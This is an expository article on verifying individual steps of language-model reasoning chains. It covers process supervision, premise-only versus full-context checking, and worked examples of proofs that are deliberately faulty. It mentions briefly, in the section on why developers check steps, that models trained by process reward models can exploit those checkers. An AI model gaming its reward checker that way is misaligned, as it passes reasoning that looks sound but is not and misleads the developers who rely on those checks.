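# Checking reasoning steps whose validity depends on distant context

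## How a step can depend on something stated much earlier

A reasoning chain is an argument written in numbered steps, each of which adds a claim, a calculation or a definition. Large language models now produce such chains in bulk, because they answer hard questions better when they write out the intermediate steps. A checker, which can be a human referee, a second language model or a program, judges whether the steps are valid. It can give one verdict on the whole chain or a verdict on each step. Step-by-step verdicts show where the fault is, but they can be difficult to reach because a step's validity can depend on something stated forty steps earlier, and the step itself may not show this.

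### Why developers check steps

AI developers care about individual steps largely because of how they train models. Outcome supervision rewards a model only for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each good step. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with x the problem, y the answer and z₁, z₂, … the steps, the outcome reward is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise, while the process reward is a sum r₁(x, z₁) + r₂(x, z₁, z₂) + …, with one term per step. Final answers are easy to grade, but a right answer can come from wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on grade-school problems. A model trained on final answers alone made at least one reasoning mistake in 12.4 percent of the solutions whose answer was correct, compared with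 3.8 percent for a model trained on feedback on steps. The two kinds of supervision gave nearly the same rate of wrong final answers, so grading only the answers would have missed the difference.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested process supervision on harder competition problems, using about 800,000 human labels on steps, and found that it also beat outcome supervision on final answers. They attribute this to the precision of the feedback, which shows where a solution went wrong. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds the safety argument that rewarding steps directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes may reinforce a bad process that happens to reach a good outcome.

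Two kinds of model do much of this checking. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a chain. A critic model is a general language model prompted to read a chain and identify its errors. The critic prompt in *PRISM* (2026), which is typical, contains the problem, all the numbered steps and the proposed answer, and asks for a score of +1, 0 or −1 on every step. Neither kind of model provides ground truth, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs can be biased and that the models they train can exploit them. Developers still rely on both. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) credits learned verifiers with an integral part in gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in solutions to open research problems. Training such a checker may not require step labels, since *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement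 Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for judging final answers correctly also improves its judgement of steps.

### Validity as a relation

Whether a step is valid depends on both the step and its context. Logicians write this relation as Γ ⊢ φ, where φ is the step's claim and Γ (capital gamma) is the collection of statements it may rest on. Oswald and Rozek (2023), in *Parallel Verification of Natural Deduction Proof Graphs*, read it as "Assuming Γ, then φ". The same φ can follow from one Γ and not from another, so a sentence is neither valid nor invalid on its own.

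In a formal system, Γ contains only the assumptions in force. For an ordinary written argument, it must contain more: the problem's hypotheses, the definitions and notation, the current case, the objects the writer has chosen, in the order they were chosen, and the results already proved from all of these. Those results are strictly redundant because they follow from the rest, but a checker without them would have to prove them again.

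A step can be valid in this sense even if one of its premises is false. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that says Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has the larger population. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference is valid. Conventions differ on how to treat steps that come after a faulty inference. Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of later logical steps undefined, most of Lightman and colleagues' labelers stopped at the first bad step, and the *PRISM* prompt requires every later step that depends on the mistake to be marked wrong.

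Balcan and colleagues express the relation as a function, a verifier that receives the problem and the steps up to number ℓ. It returns yes if step ℓ is a valid inference from the problem and all the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. They describe this as checking each step "locally", which is slightly misleading because the verifier checks one step at a time but receives everything back to the problem statement. Each term of the process reward above also takes all the steps so far as input. Under both definitions, the distant context is always available, but whether a given checker uses it is an empirical question.

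### Kinds of distant dependency

The simplest case is a step that depends on an earlier definition. For example, "log 8 = 3" is correct if step 1 set the base to 2, but not if step 1 chose the natural logarithm, which makes log 8 about 2.08. Both conventions are common, so a checker reading the equation at step 40 can't tell from that line alone which one applies. Steps can also depend on earlier declarations about objects. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, mention the opening "In this section, let S be a vector space", after which later claims use S without explaining it again.

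A step may be valid only under a case assumption made earlier in the proof. For example, x ≤ y implies x² ≤ y² when x ≥ 0, but not in general. If x = −3 and y = 2, then x ≤ y, but x² = 9 and y² = 4. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking natural-language proofs with help from the proof assistant Lean, lists ten classes of error. One covers missing cases and side conditions, and another covers lemmas applied where their hypotheses do not hold. In either class, the evidence of the error may be far from the faulty line.

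An assumption made "without loss of generality" breaks the symmetry that justifies it, and a writer can later forget this. Suppose a proof concerns two whole numbers whose sum is odd. Step 2 says "without loss of generality, a ≤ b", which is valid because the problem treats the numbers alike, so the writer may call the smaller one a. At step 20, the writer notes that exactly one of the numbers is even and adds "call it a". That would be valid on its own, but a already names the smaller number. The proof therefore covers only pairs whose smaller number is even and omits pairs such as 3 and 4.

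A step's validity can also depend on the order in which earlier quantities were chosen. To show that 1/n tends to 0, a writer takes any ε > 0, picks a whole number N greater than 1/ε, and concludes that 1/n < ε for every n ≥ N. Suppose the writer claims much later that "since ε was arbitrary, 1/N is smaller than every positive number." The writer introduced both quantities properly, but N was chosen after ε and depends on it. For ε = 0.1, the choice N = 11 works, but 1/11 is about 0.09, which is not below 0.01. *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes a rule, in the version many textbooks use, that allows generalising from a term to everything only if the term appears in no earlier hypothesis that is still open. Here the hypothesis N > 1/ε mentions ε, so the rule blocks the step. The entry notes that looking through the earlier hypotheses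 takes time in a long proof.

A step can also cite an earlier result slightly wrongly. Barkallah and colleagues show this in a proof for problem 6 of the 2024 Olympiad. One lemma established that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used this as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, and the error can be found only by comparing the later use with the earlier wording. Circular arguments are another case, because a step depends on a result that itself depends on that step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) classes circular dependencies and missing prerequisites as structural errors, and its prompt includes an instruction to describe the structural problem rather than just say that the conclusion is false.

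### Scope and discharge

Many of these statements apply to only part of the argument. The scope of an assumption is the stretch over which the writer may use it. Discharging an assumption ends that stretch, and anything that relied on the assumption then holds only conditionally. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently built the first formal systems of this kind, called natural deduction, and published them in 1934. Jaśkowski was answering a question that Jan Łukasiewicz had put to a Warsaw seminar in 1926 about how to describe formally the methods of proof that mathematicians use in practice.

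In the notation of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction*, the basic discharge rule is that if Γ, φ ⊢ ψ, then Γ ⊢ φ → ψ. After using φ to derive ψ, one may drop the assumption φ and keep "if φ then ψ". Proof by cases discharges two assumptions together. If Γ, φ ⊢ χ and Δ, ψ ⊢ χ, then Γ, Δ, φ ∨ ψ ⊢ χ. That is, if a conclusion follows in each of two cases, and at least one case must hold, the conclusion holds without assuming either case.

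Here is a faulty proof by cases. Its claim, that x² ≤ 9 whenever x ≤ 3, is false (take x = −4).

| Step | Text | Assumptions in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let x be a real number with x ≤ 3. | x ≤ 3 |
| 2 | Then 3x ≤ 9. | x ≤ 3 |
| 3 | Either x ≥ 0 or x < 0. | x ≤ 3 |
| 4 | Suppose x ≥ 0. | x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 |
| 5 | Multiplying x ≤ 3 by x gives x² ≤ 3x. | x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 |
| 6 | Since 3x ≤ 9, x² ≤ 9. | x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 |
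| 7 | Suppose instead that x < 0. | x ≤ 3, x < 0 |
| 8 | By step 2, 3x ≤ 9 here too. | x ≤ 3, x < 0 |
| 9 | Multiplying x ≤ 3 by x gives x² ≤ 3x. | x ≤ 3, x < 0 |
| 10 | Since 3x ≤ 9, x² ≤ 9. | x ≤ 3, x < 0 |

Both cases end in x² ≤ 9, so the writer discharges the two suppositions and concludes x² ≤ 9 from x ≤ 3 alone.

Steps 5 and 9 are the same sentence. Step 5 is valid because x is zero or positive there, and multiplying an inequality by such a number keeps its direction. At step 9, x is negative, so multiplying by it reverses the direction, and the correct line would be x² ≥ 3x. For example, substituting x = −4 into step 9 gives 16 ≤ −12, which is false.

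If a checker is given only steps 9 and 10, its input contains a routine multiplication and a correct combination of two inequalities, but nothing about the sign of x. Steps 5 and 6 are worded identically, so a consistent checker must give both pairs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A lenient checker misses the error at step 9, while a strict one, which rejects the multiplication because x ≥ 0 has not been established, raises a false alarm at step 5. Being better at algebra would not help, because the missing information is not in the input.

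With all ten steps in view, the checker can find x < 0 in step 7 and reject step 9. It may still fail, because the full text also includes step 5, which the two-step view leaves out. Step 5 already states x² ≤ 3x, so a checker that treats every earlier line as established will accept step 9 as a repetition. But step 5 belongs to a case that has ended by then. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a completed subproof "dead", meaning that no formula from it may be used later. Step 8 may reuse step 2 because step 2 lies outside both cases. Jaśkowski marked these limits by drawing a box around each supposition and its consequences, with the rule that nothing inside a finished box can justify a line outside it. Ordinary prose has no such boxes, so in the example only the words "suppose instead" mark the change of case, and many writers would leave them out.

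For each step of a natural-deduction proof, Oswald and Rozek's program tests whether the formulas fit the pattern of the inference rule and whether they depend on the right assumptions. Only the test on assumptions needs information from outside the step and its immediate premises.

### Distance and length

Step 9 fails because of step 7, two lines up, but in a real argument the gap may be far larger. The distance of a dependency is how many steps back the premise lies. It is easy to confuse with the length of the chain, which is the total number of steps. Adding a hundred correct but irrelevant lines between steps 7 and 9 increases both by a hundred, while adding them before step 1 increases only the length. A test of distance alone would keep the hundred lines and change only their position.

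Most studies measure the length of the input rather than the distance between a step and what it depends on. Barkallah and colleagues support their method by citing "context rot", a decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer. This definition does not take into account where the relevant lines sit in the input. Some test sets have chains so short that a step can hardly be far from what it depends on. The 1,002 chains in the main evaluation set of Jacovi and colleagues average 3.4 steps.

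The length of a reasoning chain and the distance between a step and what it depends on can affect models very differently. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested models' reasoning rather than their ability to check it. They gave sixteen open-weight models chains of rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last item followed from the first. Most models stayed close to perfect at 128 links, but each link needs only the result of the one before it, so these chains involve next to no distance. In another condition, the chain had five links, and an extra premise, placed before or after everything else, contradicted an item in the middle. Instruction-tuned models, which are built to give short direct answers, scored essentially zero, and models trained to reason at length recovered only in part.

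The design does not establish that the collapse was a failure to connect distant statements. The benchmark counted only the answer "Indeterminate" as correct, and the prompt included no instruction to give that answer when premises conflict. Testing of the smaller models also stopped once accuracy fell below 95 percent, so a small model that failed with one irrelevant rule in the prompt was never tested with 128. The reasoning models' accuracy depended on where the contradiction appeared, but some did better when it came early and others when it came late.

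### Four views on checking such steps

Most existing methods verify reasoning chains sequentially or locally, according to *LCoT-GV* (2026), and researchers disagree about how a checker should take account of statements made much earlier. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, propose identifying the few earlier statements a step relies on and checking the step against only those. Advocates of full-context checking would give the checker the whole argument, arguing that nobody knows beforehand which earlier line will matter. Barkallah and colleagues propose having a model rewrite the proof into self-contained modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checking the modules one by one. A fourth approach uses a program to track the current set of assumptions (the "assumption base"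 in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026)) and return an error when a step uses a formula that is not in it.

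## The view that each step should be checked against its premises alone

Most steps in an argument use very little of what comes before them. A line that adds two numbers needs only those numbers, and a line that applies a lemma needs the lemma and the facts that meet its conditions. These earlier statements are the step's premises, and premise-only checking shows the checker only the step and its premises. Advocates argue that this keeps each check small however long the chain gets, since a step at line 400 may have two premises just as a step at line 4 does. They add that including the rest of the text does harm, because irrelevant material easily distracts language models. The chains that Mukherjee and colleagues collected do have few premises per step, with an average of 7.3 steps and 11.3 references to premises, or about 1.5 references per step.

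### Natural Program

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first tested how well a model could check whole chains of reasoning. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six sets of problems and asked whether each chain contained a mistake. The model accepted 97 percent of the valid chains but rejected only 7 percent of the flawed ones. Its average accuracy was 52 percent, about the same as answering "correct" every time. Ling and colleagues conjectured that it did poorly because many of the earlier statements in a chain are irrelevant to any given step.

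Their remedy was a format called Natural Program. The model lists the facts in the question as numbered premises, then writes each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, for example "#7 (by #2, #5)". A separate query shows the model only that step and the cited statements, and asks whether the step follows. A chain passes only if every step passes. Average accuracy in judging chains rose to 69 percent, with 85 percent on valid chains and 54 percent on flawed ones.

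Natural Program also changes how the model writes its chains, so a more informative comparison keeps the format and varies only what the checker receives. The checker's accuracy was 69 percent when it saw only the cited statements and 57 percent when it saw all the earlier ones. Both prompts contained one worked example of checking. When Ling and colleagues removed the example but kept the short list of premises, accuracy fell to 53 percent. The example therefore raised accuracy by 16 points, compared with 12 points for removing irrelevant text.

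The method did not improve accuracy on Last Letters, where the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. Accuracy stayed at 51 percent. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step depends on all the steps before it. If so, the premises are nearly the whole context, and checking a step against its premises alone leaves out very little.

A model can also cite the wrong premises for a correct step. In one of Ling and colleagues' problems, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly computed 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. They count this as a success because the citation was wrong, but someone who only wants to know whether the reasoning is sound would call it a false alarm.

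### Extracting premises afterwards

Natural Program works only if the writer of the chain cites premises, and most chains do not. Mukherjee and colleagues instead extract the premises from a finished chain, turning it into what they call a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). They define the premises of step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps with two properties:

- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, where F equals 1 if the given statements are enough to verify the step, and 0 if they are not.
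- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ. That is, taking away any one premise leaves too little to verify the step.

The minimality condition is still in use. The extraction prompts in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) require that the target no longer follow if any listed dependency is missing.

In the faulty proof by cases from the previous section, step 5 multiplies x ≤ 3 by x, and its premises are step 1 (x ≤ 3) and step 4 (x ≥ 0). The definition fits step 9 less well. Step 9 does the same multiplication in the case x < 0, where it is invalid, so no set of statements in force there can verify it, and an extractor has to guess what the writer was relying on. This gap is awkward because a checker is meant to find invalid steps.

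Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of extracting premises. In the aggregative method, a model reads the question, all the earlier steps and the current step, and lists all its premises at once. In the dyadic method, the model judges separately whether each earlier step is a premise of the current one. A chain of 60 steps takes about 60 queries with the aggregative method and 1,770 with the dyadic method.

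They scored both methods by recall, the share of the premises a step actually relies on that the model finds, and precision, the share of the premises it names that the step actually relies on. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o's recall was 93.7 percent with the aggregative method and 99.0 percent with the dyadic one. But precision was lower with the dyadic method, 75.3 percent against 89.4, because the model often named premises of premises. On chains with artificially inserted errors, the dyadic method also had lower recall, 79.4 percent against 94.7.

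The method that uses less computation is thus also better overall, but it requires the model to read the whole chain up to the current step. Premise-only checking moves the work of reading a long text from judging steps to finding their premises, which helps only if finding the premises is easier.

After extraction, a model checks each step in isolation for mathematical errors and checks whether it is logically consistent with its premises. A program then follows the premise links through the chain. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an accumulation error. The comparison of Texas and California in the previous section would get this label, because the inference is valid but the Texas figure is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call an error that starts in the step itself a native error.

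### What PARC gained and what it cost

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on PERL, a dataset they built of 607 reasoning chains. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH (a collection of competition problems), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. The researchers sampled solutions with right and wrong final answers, and GPT-4o made extra flawed chains by inserting an error into correct ones and adjusting the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found discrepancies in 4 premise annotations and 5 error annotations, so the reference labels seem to be wrong about 6 or 7 percent of the time.

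Larger models found most of the premises. Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96 to 98 percent on all four collections, while GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B ranged from about 89 to 95 percent. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 60 to 73 percent. The next table shows how accurately three models classified steps, first when given all the earlier steps and then when given only the premises that the same model had extracted.

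| Model and problems | Overall, full context | Overall, premises only | Correct chains, full context | Correct chains, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 68.5% | 79.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 66.5% | 76.5% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 71.4% | 81.9% | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 69.8% | 75.5% | 96.2% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 58.6% | 64.5% | 91.9% | 65.4% |
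| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 60.2% | 54.9% | 90.6% | 51.0% |

Overall accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points in most of these rows, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 points on MATH. On correct chains, accuracy fell in every row except the first. When the models saw all the earlier steps, they marked nearly every step correct, which raises accuracy on correct chains but misses errors in flawed ones. When they saw only the premises, they found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

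The overall figures may give too little weight to false alarms. With premise-only checking, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH rose from 55.6 to 70.9 percent on naturally flawed chains and from 72.8 to 79.3 percent on chains with inserted errors, but fell from 96.2 to 77.9 percent on correct ones. The plain average of the three groups rose by about 1 point, while the reported overall accuracy rose by almost 6. A developer whose model mostly writes correct chains could well be worse off with premise-only checking.

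It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the shorter context. The full-context checker had to choose among four labels in a single answer, while the premise-only checker answered separate questions and a program then identified the accumulation errors. The gain was largest on those errors. On flawed GSM8K chains, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 12 to 57.5 percent on accumulation errors and from 60.9 to 75.3 percent on native errors. A fairer test would give the full-context checker the same separate questions and run the same program on its verdicts. Ling and colleagues' comparison of full and minimal premises comes closer to isolating the effect of context, but it used a much weaker model.

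PERL also contains few opportunities for distant dependencies. The longest path of premise links in a chain averages 6.0 of 7.3 steps, so most steps build on something very recent. Mukherjee and colleagues motivate their method partly by dependencies on steps far back in the chain, but they do not report how far back the premises lie or whether recall falls with distance. School problems also have few of the nested cases and temporary assumptions that make a distant premise hard to identify.

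### Keeping only verified claims

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that trims the context differently, keeping earlier claims that have passed the check and dropping those that have failed, whether or not the current step needs them. ARES divides a chain into base claims, which come with the problem, and derived claims, which the model adds. It uses a language model as the entailment model E(P, H), which estimates the probability that a set of claims P implies a claim H.

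ARES goes through the derived claims in order. If the entailment model gives the first claim a probability of 0.8, ARES adds it to the premises with probability 0.8. It then scores the second claim against the resulting premises, and continues to the end of the chain. ARES repeats this process many times, so a doubtful claim supports later ones in only some of the runs. It then averages each claim's probabilities across the runs, and a low average marks an error.

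The guarantee in the title concerns the number of runs. For m derived claims, ARES needs N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs for all the estimated scores to lie within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, 10 claims need 265 runs and 60 claims need 355, so the number of runs grows slowly with the number of claims. But the "true value" is the average that the same entailment model would produce over infinitely many runs, so the theorem bounds sampling error, not the model's own errors. If the model accepts an invalid step every time, more runs only increase confidence in the wrong score. You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES can improve only on models that already judge entailment correctly.

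To test ARES on long chains, the researchers generated puzzles called ClaimTrees. Each has rules such as AZ → DG, meaning that anyone who has AZ may derive DG. The researchers shuffled the rules, removed one, and wrote a chain that uses the missing rule anyway. They counted every claim from that point on as unsound. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES achieved a macro-F1 of 90.3 percent, 27.6 points above the best rival. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into an F1 score for sound claims and another for unsound claims, then averages the two. On chains of 50 steps, ARES scored 89 percent, while the same entailment model scored 34 percent when given all the earlier claims.

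Much of this gap comes from how an error is defined. In one of the paper's examples, a chain derives SG by a rule that does not exist, then derives C6 by a rule that does, SG → C6. Given all the earlier claims, the entailment model rejected the derivation of SG but accepted the derivation of C6 with probability 1. Accepting C6 is correct if SG is taken as a premise, but the reference label for that step is "unsound" because the chain never established SG. A program that followed the premise links, as in PARC, would have converted the model's two verdicts into the expected labels. When You and colleagues inserted faulty steps that no later step relied on, the methods that read all the earlier claims did about as well as ARES.

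ARES also had little advantage on more natural chains. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 64.0 percent on the benchmark PRMBench, against 64.3 for a model that judged the whole chain at once. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces from reasoning models, it scored 70.8 percent, against 69.9 for the entailment model given all the earlier claims. You et al. explain that errors in these datasets propagate less and that the labels do not always mark propagation.

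Their puzzles offer some evidence about why full context hurts. They added irrelevant claims to some puzzles and lengthened the chain of reasoning in others. The rival methods lost more accuracy from the longer chains than from the irrelevant claims. If the same is true of ordinary arguments, false claims in the context reduce accuracy more than irrelevant ones do, and Ling and colleagues' explanation accounts for at most part of the effect.

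The chains in ClaimTrees are long, but each step needs only the previous result and one rule, which the step quotes. The chains contain no cases or temporary suppositions, and it is hard to see how ARES would handle either. "Suppose x ≥ 0" is neither a base claim nor a consequence of earlier claims, so ARES might drop it and then reject the valid step 5. If ARES kept the supposition, step 5 would pass and stay among the premises after its case had ended, and the invalid step 9 would then pass because it repeats step 5.

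### Missed premises and expired assumptions

Premise-only checking is only as good as the premise extraction, and small extraction errors add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument has 60 premise links and an extractor finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It misses three on average and has about a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding them all. On a chain with 11 links, roughly the PERL average, that chance is 57 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding all 60, the extractor would need to find each with probability 0.998. Real misses probably cluster in difficult passages, which would make a perfect extraction more likely than it is under independence. But the difficult links are likely to be ones the text leaves implicit, such as which case is in force.

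A missed premise makes a sound step look unsupported. If the extractor omits x ≥ 0 from the premises of step 5, a careful checker will reject the step. The program that follows the links will then wrongly mark step 6 as an accumulation error because it uses step 5, along with any later steps that depend on it.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) applied the aggregative method to 13 long reasoning traces, each with 28 to 154 checkable sentences. Its pipeline extracted premises with GPT-5, translated each step and its premises into formulas for Z3, a program that tests logical constraints, and searched the web for evidence on factual claims. The pipeline found 80 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt on each sentence. But only 31 percent of the steps it flagged were real errors, compared with 43 percent for the simple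 prompt. Error propagation accounted for 44 percent of the false alarms, because the pipeline misjudged a few early steps and then flagged many later ones.

Precision was worst on the longest traces, averaging about 0.11 on the five with more than 100 checkable sentences and about 0.42 on the other eight. The simple prompt's precision also fell, but by less, from about 0.50 to 0.32. Thirteen traces is a small sample, and missed premises are only one possible cause of the drop. The solver also rejects any step with an unstated assumption, and the translation into formulas can contain errors. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because they designed the system for a person who reviews the flagged steps.

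Unstated assumptions are a problem for any method that relies on earlier lines alone. *VeriCoT* (2025) gives an example in which a step depends on a father being a parent, but no line of the chain says so. Its system has a model propose missing premises and keeps only those that are consistent with what the chain has established.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the most important measure for extraction because they think an extra premise does not make a step harder to verify. This view has logical support for valid steps, since adding a statement ψ never makes a valid inference invalid (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, ψ ⊢ φ). But an extra premise can make an invalid step look valid. If the extractor gives step 9 the supposition x ≥ 0 from step 4, which the writer has by then discharged, then x² ≤ 3x follows from the premises, and the checker will accept an invalid step. If the extractor also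 supplies x < 0 from step 7, the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic, so a solver that tests only whether the conclusion follows would accept any conclusion.

Extra premises are therefore safe only where everything earlier still applies. That is roughly true of school word problems, but not of proofs with cases, proofs by contradiction, or proofs that reuse a symbol with a new meaning. Even where it is true, PARC labels a correct step an accumulation error if a spurious link connects it to a faulty step. GPT-4o's precision on MATH was 69 percent, so nearly a third of the links it identified were not premises according to the reference labels.

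Some recent systems have partial protections. The prompt that selects premises for an automated theorem prover in *LogicGraph* (2026) includes an instruction to leave out the negated assumption in a proof by contradiction, which covers one kind of temporary assumption. VeriCoT's consistency test would keep x ≥ 0 out of the case x < 0 if the list of established statements contained x < 0 and nothing left over from the earlier case. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has the model give each premise link a confidence between 0 and 1, with lower values for links that the text only implies. A checker could use these values to keep doubtful links and so miss fewer premises. They would not help with step 9, because its writer may well have been relying on step 5. A high confidence in that link would then be accurate, even though the link is illegitimate.

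A better rule might be to give the checker every assumption in force at a step, along with the premises the step appears to use. A step rarely lies inside more than a few nested assumptions, so this would add little text. The checker would then receive x < 0 with step 9, which is enough to reject the step. But an extractor that looks only for the lines a step uses does not identify the assumptions in force, so the rule needs another way to find them. Barkallah and colleagues try to provide one with modules that inherit the assumptions of the sections around them.

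### How to label an accumulation error

A process reward model usually learns from one label per step, so its developers must decide whether an accumulation error counts as right or wrong.

Many researchers avoid deciding whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier error is itself correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a chain that drops a pair of parentheses in step 2 and then correctly evaluates the altered expression. The paper treats the correctness of the later steps as undefined and discards everything after the first error. ProcessBench, a widely used test, requires finding only the first faulty step, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning the chain up to a given step, instead of individual steps. Once a prefix contains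 an error, every longer prefix does too, so the labels are always consistent, but they carry no information about the steps after the first error.

Others mark every step after the first error as wrong. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) trains its reward model this way, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents its model's low rewards after the first error as an advantage. This is reasonable for short chains, where a model that has gone wrong usually stays wrong, but current reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes.

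*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how self-correction affects the judgments of existing reward models. It compared error-free solutions with solutions in which the model had made a mistake and then fixed it, all with correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 98 percent of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88 percent of the self-corrected ones. For MathShepherd-PRM-7B, the figures were 79 and 27 percent, respectively.

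Yang and colleagues label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach that is free of it. A reward model they trained on 1.7 million samples labelled this way had a step-level F1 of 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best model. The test labels probably follow the same convention, which would favour their model. But it also did better on a test that does not depend on the convention, picking a correct solution from 64 candidates for problems from MATH 81.6 percent of the time, against 77.8 percent for the next best model.

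*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it merely restates an earlier mistake, but as incorrect if it uses the mistake to reach a further conclusion. It gives the incorrect step the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a chain of reasoning falsely reports a dog's bark and later uses it to choose an answer, the benchmark classifies the later step as a propagated perception error rather than a new reasoning error.

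Both simple labels have drawbacks in training. PERL contains 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors. If a developer labelled all of them wrong, about half of the negative labels would be on valid inferences, and the model might learn to avoid good reasoning. If the developer labelled accumulation errors right, training would reward the model for building on a false claim and give it less reason to go back and fix it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a very small model, trained only with rewards for individual steps, often produced reasoning that was plausible line by line but contradicted itself overall. That study did not vary the label for accumulation errors, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of rewarding local validity.

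A sensible compromise would be to penalise the step where the error enters, give accumulation errors a reward of zero, and reward valid steps that do not depend on the error. The model would then gain nothing by continuing from a false claim, but would receive rewards again once it had corrected the claim. Yang and colleagues report results that suggest rewarding the correction is worthwhile, but they do not compare a zero reward with a negative one. The compromise also requires knowing which later steps depend on the error. Premise links supply that information, but a missed link would give an accumulation error the full reward, and a spurious link would deny a sound step its reward.

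## The view that the checker must read the whole argument

An argument can fail even though every step is valid. The writer may have left out a case, or two passages may conflict although each is fine on its own. A checker that judges steps one at a time then has no step to reject, however well it chooses the premises. Advocates of full-context checking conclude that the checker has to read the whole argument and check whether it proves its intended conclusion.

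### Errors that lie in no single step

Consider the claim that n³ leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4 for every whole number n, with this proof:

1. If n = 4k, then n³ = 64k³, which leaves remainder 0.
2. If n = 4k + 1, then n³ = 64k³ + 48k² + 12k + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
3. If n = 4k + 2, then n³ = 64k³ + 96k² + 48k + 8, which leaves remainder 0.

All three steps are correct, but the claim is false. The proof omits numbers of the form 4k + 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Premise links don't help, because a missing case has no links. If a developer rewards a model for each valid step, this proof earns full marks. To find the error, a checker has to compare the list of cases with the words "every whole number".

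*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this error among ten ways models' proofs fail. Its example is an analysis that divides functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, which leaves out functions that change sign.

Two distant lemmas can also depend on each other. Suppose Lemma 2 states that a certain increasing sequence is bounded, because it converges by Lemma 9 and every convergent sequence is bounded. Forty steps later, Lemma 9 states that the sequence converges, because it is increasing and, by Lemma 2, bounded. Each inference is valid given the lemma it cites, but both lemmas are false for the increasing sequence 1, 2, 3, …

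A term can change meaning partway through an argument. Suppose step 5 defines the divisors of a number as the smaller numbers that divide it, so the divisors of 2 add up to 1, and so do those of 3. Step 50 cites a standard theorem that if two numbers have no common factor, the sum of the divisors of their product is the product of their divisor sums. Step 51 concludes that the divisors of 6 add up to 1 × 1 = 1, but under the definition in step 5 they add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The theorem applies when every number counts as one of its own divisors. The sums for 2 and 3 are then 3 and 4, and the sum for 6 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, which is 3 × 4. A checker that looks up the theorem will find it correct, and the multiplication in step 51 is correct too. The error appears only when the checker compares step 50 with step 5.

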